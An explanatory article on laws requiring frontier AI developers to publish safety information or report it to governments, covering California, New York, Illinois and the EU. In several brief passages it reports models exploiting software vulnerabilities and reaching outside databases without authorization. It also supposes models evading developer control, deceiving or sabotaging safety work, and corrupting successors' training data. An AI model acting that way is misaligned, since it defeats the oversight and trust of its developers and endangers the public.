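# Transparency requirements and reporting requirements for powerful AI models

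## Two ways to get safety information from AI developers

Transparency requirements and reporting requirements legally require the companies behind the most powerful AI models to disclose what they know about the dangers of those models. A transparency requirement makes a company publish information. A reporting requirement makes it send information, usually more detailed, to a government authority, which may keep it confidential. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes since 2025 that contain both, and the European Union's AI Act combines them differently. These laws target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

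### The information gap

A frontier developer knows far more about its models than any government does. Its staff train the models, test them for dangerous abilities, use them in-house before release, and keep the logs when they misbehave. Outsiders can experiment with the released models and read what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a review of the research for California's governor, describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. According to the report, outsiders lack information about where developers get their data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and what the models do once people use them.

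Voluntary publication had already narrowed the information gap, though unevenly. In the opening findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, California's legislature wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, but that not every developer gave consistent and sufficient information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's text.

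SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new model they deploy, but it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The requirement therefore doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Legislators addressed these models with a reporting requirement instead. Developers must periodically send the state an internal-use risk summary, which covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

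Governments want this information partly because they do not yet know what else to require. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. They point out that within a year of the law's passage, models were documented exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and getting into outside databases without authorization, risks that had previously been hypothetical. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later, better-informed laws.

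A disclosure law can only reveal information that someone already has. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has done little assessment will have little to report. The law partly offsets this by also requiring those developers to describe how they assess such risks and to follow the methods they describe, but the company still largely decides how thorough those methods are.

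### Publication and reporting compared

| | Transparency requirement | Reporting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Everyone | A government authority named in the law |
| Detail | Often summaries, less any passages the developer redacts | Usually more, including matters too sensitive to publish |
| Confidentiality | None after publication | Officials restrict access, and the law may bar release under public-records rules |
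| Timing | At or before a model's release, and after changes to the safety framework | On a schedule, or within a deadline after an incident |
| Intended use | Public scrutiny, comparison between companies, holding a company to its word | Risk assessment and response by the state |

The row on detail describes a tendency that the American state laws follow only loosely. The internal-use document that SB 53 requires is a summary, and a report of a critical safety incident (an event that meets the statute's definition of a serious failure) need contain little more than a date, a reason and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. So California officials may receive facts that the public does not, but little detail about any of them. On paper, the European system calls for considerably more.

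Legislators use these terms inconsistently. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* separates them most clearly, with publication duties under the heading "Transparency requirements" and duties owed to the state in the next section, "Reporting". In its findings, California's legislature calls for mandatory "reporting" to inform both the government and the public. The New York act copies that sentence but replaces "reporting" with "disclosures". The term "transparency report" adds to the confusion because it refers to a document that companies publish. Developers often call this document a system card or model card. It is released with a particular model and describes that model's uses, limits and risk tests, whereas the safety framework sets out how the company handles catastrophic risk across all its frontier models.

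### How both differ from licensing

Neither duty in itself forbids anyone to build or release a model. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission from an authority to operate, and the authority can refuse. Pre-release approval requires such permission for each model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals.

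The idea came back briefly in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to models before release.

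The state laws do not require developers to get a model approved. A developer that publishes alarming test results on time has met its transparency requirement, and SB 53 gives no official the power to hold the model back. New York and Illinois require the largest developers to register. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment toward the cost of administering the law. The statement lists company names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither statute requires the agency to weigh a model's dangers before accepting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

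The framework duty includes a more serious constraint, which is that the largest developers must comply with their own published frameworks. If a company has written that it will not release a model above a certain level of capability without certain safeguards, it can be fined for doing so. This makes a voluntary limit legally binding, at least until the company changes it. The company may revise its framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

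### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share their main definitions almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as one regulatory template. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. This figure is the total amount of computation used in training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not the speed of the computers. American legislators took the idea of a computation threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

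A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. In all three statutes, though, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under that clause.

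"Catastrophic risk" also has a fixed meaning in these statutes: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
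- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Much that people worry about in AI, from discrimination to job losses, falls outside.

Both thresholds are rough proxies. Computation is a proxy for a model's capability, and revenue for a company's ability to handle the paperwork. Because revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, a well-funded laboratory with little income could train a dangerous model and face only the lighter duties. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 goes some way toward this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies,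 or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

The European Union's AI Act is broader than American state laws. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep documentation, and places heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. The Act has no revenue test. According to CSIS, European rules also cover harms that American state laws do not, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage.

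### From voluntary promises to statutes

Companies promised most of this before any law required it, in two sets of commitments that carried no fines for breaking them. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on their capabilities and limits. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 leading companies, by CSIS's count, agreed to write and publish safety frameworks.

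California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). Industry strongly opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked three senior academics and policy figures to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

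The resulting California Report of June 17, 2025, is the source of the phrase "trust but verify", which people now apply to these laws. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They proposed that policymakers build on companies' expertise, require companies to publish information to clear standards, and set up independent checks on their claims through third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 applies this idea by having companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

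Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which seems fair.

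SB 53 provides only limited verification of what developers report. The attorney general can sue over materially false statements, employees who work on safety risks have legal protection if they speak up, and the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports. But the law gives the state no power to inspect developers and requires no independent audit. CSIS notes that a requirement to retain an outside evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text. The law's main addition is that companies can no longer quietly abandon their earlier promises.

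New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that this version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

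Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment added the $500 million revenue test and lowered the maximum penalties. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also moved the act's start date from the ninetieth day after enactment to January 1, 2027. Older summaries of the act therefore often give the wrong scope, fines and dates.

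Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law follows the same template but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

The European Union legislated earlier than any of them. Its lawmakers rewrote the draft AI Act in 2023 to cover general-purpose models and completed it in June 2024. The duties for those models began on August 2, 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign the Code send a detailed safety and security document, called the model report, to the European Commission's AI Office.

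| Law | Covered developers | Start date | Receiving authority | Enforcer | Publication or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | Both |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the new office for missing or false disclosure statements | Both |
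| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency for missing or false disclosure statements | Both |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | EU AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | Both, with most safety detail going to the AI Office |

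The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to summarize in each transparency report the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks. The act doesn't delay this duty, so it begins in January 2027, a year before Illinois requires developers to have a framework. The practical effect is probably small, since companies of that size will already need a framework for California and New York.

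## How publication to everyone works

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report. The framework matters more, because most of the safety content in the report describes how the company applied its framework to a particular model.

### What California and New York require

The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten topics that a framework must address. Several follow a model toward release. The company must describe how it defines the levels of capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests whether a model has reached one, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before deploying the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover:

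- its use of outside assessors
- its use of national and international standards
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
- its response to critical safety incidents
- its internal governance
- how it decides when to update the framework
- the risks of its own internal use, including that a model gets around the company's oversight

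California's SB 53 specifies the topics a company must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. It sets no danger threshold or minimum safeguard of its own. New York's wording is slightly stricter. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The topics are the same, and the difference in wording may matter little until someone has to decide in a real case how much detail is enough.

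The company must review its framework at least once a year, and it must publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

A company must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These facts don't show whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card with this content satisfies the law, so the large companies could keep a format they already used. They may redact sensitive passages if they explain why.

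According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the state.

New York also requires its new office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders will see which companies accept that the law covers them. The office may consider further publication requirements, such as what a company must reveal after an incident, so the duties could grow without another statute.

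### Two rival designs

Anthropic had proposed a similar law in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company describes publication as an interim step while industry, governments and academics agree on safety standards. It argues that detailed government rules would soon be outdated because methods for testing models become obsolete within months.

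The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs many startups, favors a much shorter document. Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a brief fact sheet for people who use AI products.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | AI Model Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Developers above a cutoff such as $100 million revenue, or $1 billion of research or capital spending | Developers of base models, but not companies that adapt them |
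| Safety framework | Required | Required, with a named corporate officer responsible for it | None |
| Document for each model | Seven basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | System card with tests, results and safeguards | Training-data cutoff date, release date, languages, headquarters, terms of service, standard benchmark scores |
| Statement of compliance | Not required, but a false one is illegal | Required and public | None |

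Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is stricter than SB 53 because it makes companies certify that they comply, which gives enforcers a specific statement to prove false. It is more lenient in giving companies 30 days to correct a violation, which the New York act does not. A company that released a model without its system card could publish the card three weeks later and presumably face no penalty, although many people would already be using the model. Anthropic also stood to gain from the proposal, which would have prevented rivals from withdrawing their frameworks. It would have required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a framework of this kind.

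Perault objects to broader mandates because they impose fixed costs. If the law punishes errors, every company has to spend money to avoid them. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a startup may not have even one. Differing state laws multiply the work, and Perault expects the industry to become more concentrated as a result. He also argues that compelled predictions about risk violate the First Amendment.

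The cost argument is a good one against rules that apply to every developer, but it is much weaker against SB 53. The law applies only to companies that have started an enormous training run, and those with revenue below $500 million have to publish only the seven basic facts, which overlap with Perault's list. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither duty requires regular paperwork. Perault's fact sheet also serves a different purpose, since it would help someone choose a chatbot but contains nothing about catastrophic risk.

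The worry about incumbents could return if legislatures add to these duties. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to go further, and that one expert thought this might hinder the company's competitors.

### How publication can change conduct

A published document has an effect only if someone uses it, and the people best placed to use it read it for different reasons.

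A binding framework defines what counts as a breach, so a vague promise is safer for a company to make than a precise one. Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) finds that the compliance framework's clause on updates follows SB 53 almost verbatim.

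Outside researchers can check a company's reasoning for mistakes, and they can repeat some of the company's tests once a model is on sale. To repeat a test, they need to know how the company ran it, but summaries often leave that out.

Publication also helps employees expose broken commitments. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking. Anthropic argues that lying about compliance should be illegal because existing protections would then apply to an employee who exposes the lie. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test could cite the published commitment and a legal duty, where previously they could only have complained of carelessness.

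Publication also lets customers compare suppliers and lets rivals copy each other. Perault expects companies to voluntarily imitate or improve on Anthropic's published policy. Something like this has happened, since Zhu counts twelve developers that have published frameworks. But copying can also lower standards, because if a leading company publicly loosens a commitment without consequences, its competitors learn that they can do the same.

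### Why companies might disclose without a law

Economists have a well-known argument that competition alone should bring out most of this information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In their models, a seller knows the quality of its product and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers understand this, so they treat silence as a bad sign.

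Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers assume a silent company has the average score of all silent companies. If every company is silent, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by disclosing its score. The remaining silent companies then range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. Silence "unravels" in this way until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

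Now suppose that disclosing hurts a company as much as losing 20 points would. The company discloses only if its score minus 20 is higher than the credit it would get for staying silent.

| Round | Silence is worth (free disclosure) | Who discloses | Silence is worth (disclosure costs 20) | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 70 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 35 | Above 55 |
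| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 27.5 | Above 47.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 23.75 | Above 43.75 |
| End point | 0 | Almost everyone | 20 | Above 40 |

The process stops at 40 because a company there earns 40 − 20 = 20 by disclosing, the same as the average of the silent companies below it. In general, the cutoff is twice the cost, so nobody discloses if the cost is 50 points or more. The companies that stay silent are always the least safe, which is the best economic case for a mandate.

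Several of the argument's assumptions fail for frontier AI. One is that a company knows its own score, but tests for dangerous abilities are immature. Outsiders can't tell a company that hasn't measured a risk from one that has measured it and is hiding the result. Another assumption is that disclosures are true, which outsiders often can't confirm.

The theory also assumes that customers notice when a developer stays silent, and that they care. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholarship finding that most people can neither understand nor use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. Even a well-informed customer might not pay much for safety, because people buy a model for what it does for them, and most victims of a catastrophe would never have been its customers. I think this is the theory's most damaging problem,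 because better documents would not solve it.

Besides requiring paperwork, disclosure can harm a developer, because detailed safety results can help rivals, attackers and anyone planning a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer that admits to training on copyrighted work may face claims far larger than the penalty for saying nothing.

### What companies published before the laws took effect

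The longest-running measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its own practices, gathered the information themselves for six that did not submit one, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

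The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the team scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Simple unravelling would instead predict that the better companies score well above the rest. The scores don't test that prediction directly, because the index measures how much a company reveals, not how safe it is.

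The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the idea that customers can push suppliers to disclose. But the three companies' lead is widest on data and computing resources, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The average score was 37 in 2023, when the team used only information that was already public, and 58 in 2024, when companies could submit new information. It fell to 41 in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14. Some of the fall probably comes from the scoring, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team changed the indicators that year and made several harder to meet. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, and that decline doesn't depend on the scoring.

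The index found that companies published plenty of safety test results but gave outsiders limited means of checking them. Companies often said little about their methods, gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only sometimes let third parties test models before release. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or how the companies reduce them. The index came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline for judging the law.

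### Late, disputed and quietly changed documents

Companies had missed their own publication promises before any state law applied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and didn't publish a model card until April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Both explanations could reappear under SB 53. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law, which leaves room to argue about "experimental" releases. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the computation used to train it, which Wan and colleagues found companies are especially secretive about. An outsider who sees no transparency report may therefore be unable to tell whether the company owed one. However, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider,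 when it recommends changes to the definitions, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work once its cybersecurity risk was "high". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that the company treated as high risk in that category, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project said that OpenAI released it without the extra safeguards.

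OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It said this model lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

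Publication partly worked in this case, because the Midas Project could compare two public documents and find an apparent contradiction. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. If a company can use the document announcing a release to settle what an ambiguous phrase in its framework means, the framework restrains it less than a reader would expect.

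Companies can also change their commitments. Zhu collected 43 versions of developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, checking whether companies explained what had changed in their own accounts of each revision. They did not clearly explain 64% of material changes. That figure includes changes they mentioned without giving the direction or substance, but they did not mention 30% of material changes at all. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

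These figures are provisional. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic is one of the companies in the sample, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The figures also don't measure how often companies broke the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification, but the company can do so in general terms without listing each commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well, which seems likely to add little work, since the company must already know what it changed.

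### Three ways disclosure laws fail

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure policies commonly have three gaps. They write about laws on training data, but their categories also fit safety documents. These critics support transparency. One of them, Bommasani, co-wrote the California Report and also worked on the index.

A specification gap exists when the information a law requires can't achieve the law's purpose. SB 53 does better here than the data laws because its subject, catastrophic risk, is fairly clear, and it requires large developers to summarize their assessments of that risk. But a summary may not let an expert judge whether a test was sound. Zhu's finding about revisions is another example, since readers need to know what changed but the law only requires developers to explain why.

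The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what companies do. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but federal regulators later abandoned random checks. The paper recommends that a law name a responsible agency, fund it adequately and set penalties in proportion to the violation. SB 53 names the attorney general as its enforcer, which California's training-data law does not do. The attorney general's resources are less certain, though Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the office was building an AI accountability program that February. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks small, since it is under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company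 large enough to face it.

Safety claims are in one respect easier to check than claims about training data, because outsiders can test what a released model will do but can rarely tell from a model what its developer trained it on. They can't test models that a company keeps in-house, and they can't easily see what a model could do without its safeguards.

The impact gap, between publishing information and changing anyone's behavior, is the hardest to assess. The large companies' middling index scores suggest weak pressure from customers and the public. Zhu comes closest to measuring behavior by tracking what companies promised to do, and found that 75% of the changes traced in published frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Companies may have had good reason to drop some commitments as they learned which tests were useful. Still, publishing the frameworks did not stop companies from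 loosening them.

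## How confidential reporting to government works

A confidential report helps oversight only if someone in government reads it, can ask about what it leaves out, and can act on the answer. Governments have proposed or adopted three designs since 2023. The US federal government proposed to question developers every quarter but never began. California and New York chose short summaries. The European Union asks for long documents and has the power to investigate.

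### The federal scheme of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that excelled, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

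Presidents need authority from Congress to demand such information. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to keep American industry ready to support national defense. It lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industrial capacity. The Commerce Department therefore had to present safety questions as matters of defense supply. In the Federal Register (2024), it argued that the government could hardly use unreliable models where accidents might kill people, so it needed to know how companies tested them. It also wanted the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. This was partly to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

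On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule that would make the reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer the bureau found incomplete, and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. After notifying the bureau once, a company would have to write again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

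The bureau's questions had to cover four topics, and it could add others:

- training activities and plans, including the security of the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- red-team results, and what the company had done in response
- anything else about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had noted that the executive order demanded "information, reports, or records" without specifying what these should contain. The exchange of questions dealt with that problem, because officials who received a vague answer could ask again. The rule would also have informed officials of some training runs months before they began, while the state laws require a transparency report only when a company releases the model.

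The proposal covered computing clusters whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs fall short of the maximum. The government would have learned from the cluster reports which companies were able to train a frontier model, regardless of what those companies reported about their plans.

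The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time.

Commerce was vaguer about how it would use the answers. It mentioned investing in defense, supporting the development of particular models and making sure safeguards were adequate, but the rule gave the bureau no power to delay or stop a training run.

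President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule, and the quarterly reports never started. One advantage of the state statutes is that, unlike an executive order, they can't be revoked by a president.

### Short summaries in California and New York

Under SB 53, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of risks from using its models internally. It does this every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. Companies submit the summaries through an online portal. The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute's wording and gives no further instructions on what a summary should contain. The statute doesn't set a minimum level of detail either, so a company with a 100-page assessment could probably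 comply by sending a page or two.

Once a summary arrives, the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, sets few other rules for handling the summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports, may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and must write an annual report about them, but those provisions don't mention the summaries. The office also has no express power to ask a company follow-up questions.

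An official can still read a summary and call the company, but the company may decline to elaborate. The attorney general can sue a large developer that sends no summary or puts a materially misleading statement in one. But the attorney general has to find out about the problem first, and the statute has no procedure for the office that receives the summaries to pass on a suspicious one.

From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to send New York the same kind of summary, but its officials will have more freedom in how they use it. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide to the act, the new office in the Department of Financial Services may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. An official who reads about a worrying biology result could therefore alert a federal agency. IRMI also notes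 that the office may adopt rules to carry out the act. Those rules could presumably specify what a summary must contain, which would make it much easier to compare companies' filings.

New York's disclosure statements should also help, because officials can use the list of registered companies to see which ones haven't sent a summary. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies must send one.

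### Full reports in the European Union

As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, the EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, which can start well before a model goes on sale. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's computation threshold.

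A company that has signed the Code of Practice also gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework, and delivers the model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The model report explains which systemic risks the company considered, how it tested for them, what safeguards it applied and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds.

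The public gets much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material. Large American developers will still publish a good deal because SB 53 requires it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can formally request documents and information from a company, whether or not the company has signed the Code. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ultimately order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

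A company that gives incorrect or incomplete answers to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These powers are two months old, so there is little evidence to judge them by yet.

| | Commerce proposal, 2024 | California | New York | European Union |
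|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A current or planned training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | The company's own assessment of risk from internal use | Same as California | A model that meets the threshold, then its release |
| What officials receive | Answers to their questions | A summary | A summary | The framework and model report |
| What they can ask next | Further questions, with deadlines | Nothing the company must answer | Potentially more, if the office adopts rules | Formal requests for information, then their own tests |
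| What they can do | Inform defense policy | Attorney general can sue over missing or misleading summaries | Same, and can alert other government bodies | Fine the company, or restrict or withdraw the model |

The European system has the strongest written rules, but a company's model report isn't due until it releases the model in Europe. A model that stays in-house for a year might therefore have no report during that year, and this gap is where the state laws are most useful.

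### Why internal use is the best case for reporting

Outsiders can't test a model that is used only inside the company, so they usually have only the developer's account of it. Developers also give these models unusually sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A model that pursued goals its developers did not intend, or that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data.

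A report filed when a model is released would come too late to prevent any of this. Anthropic, for example, tested its Mythos Preview model for unintended behavior for 24 hours, then used it widely within the company during the later stages of development. Charnock and colleagues' proposal also covers publicly available models when a developer uses them for sensitive work, because these models can do similar damage with the same access.

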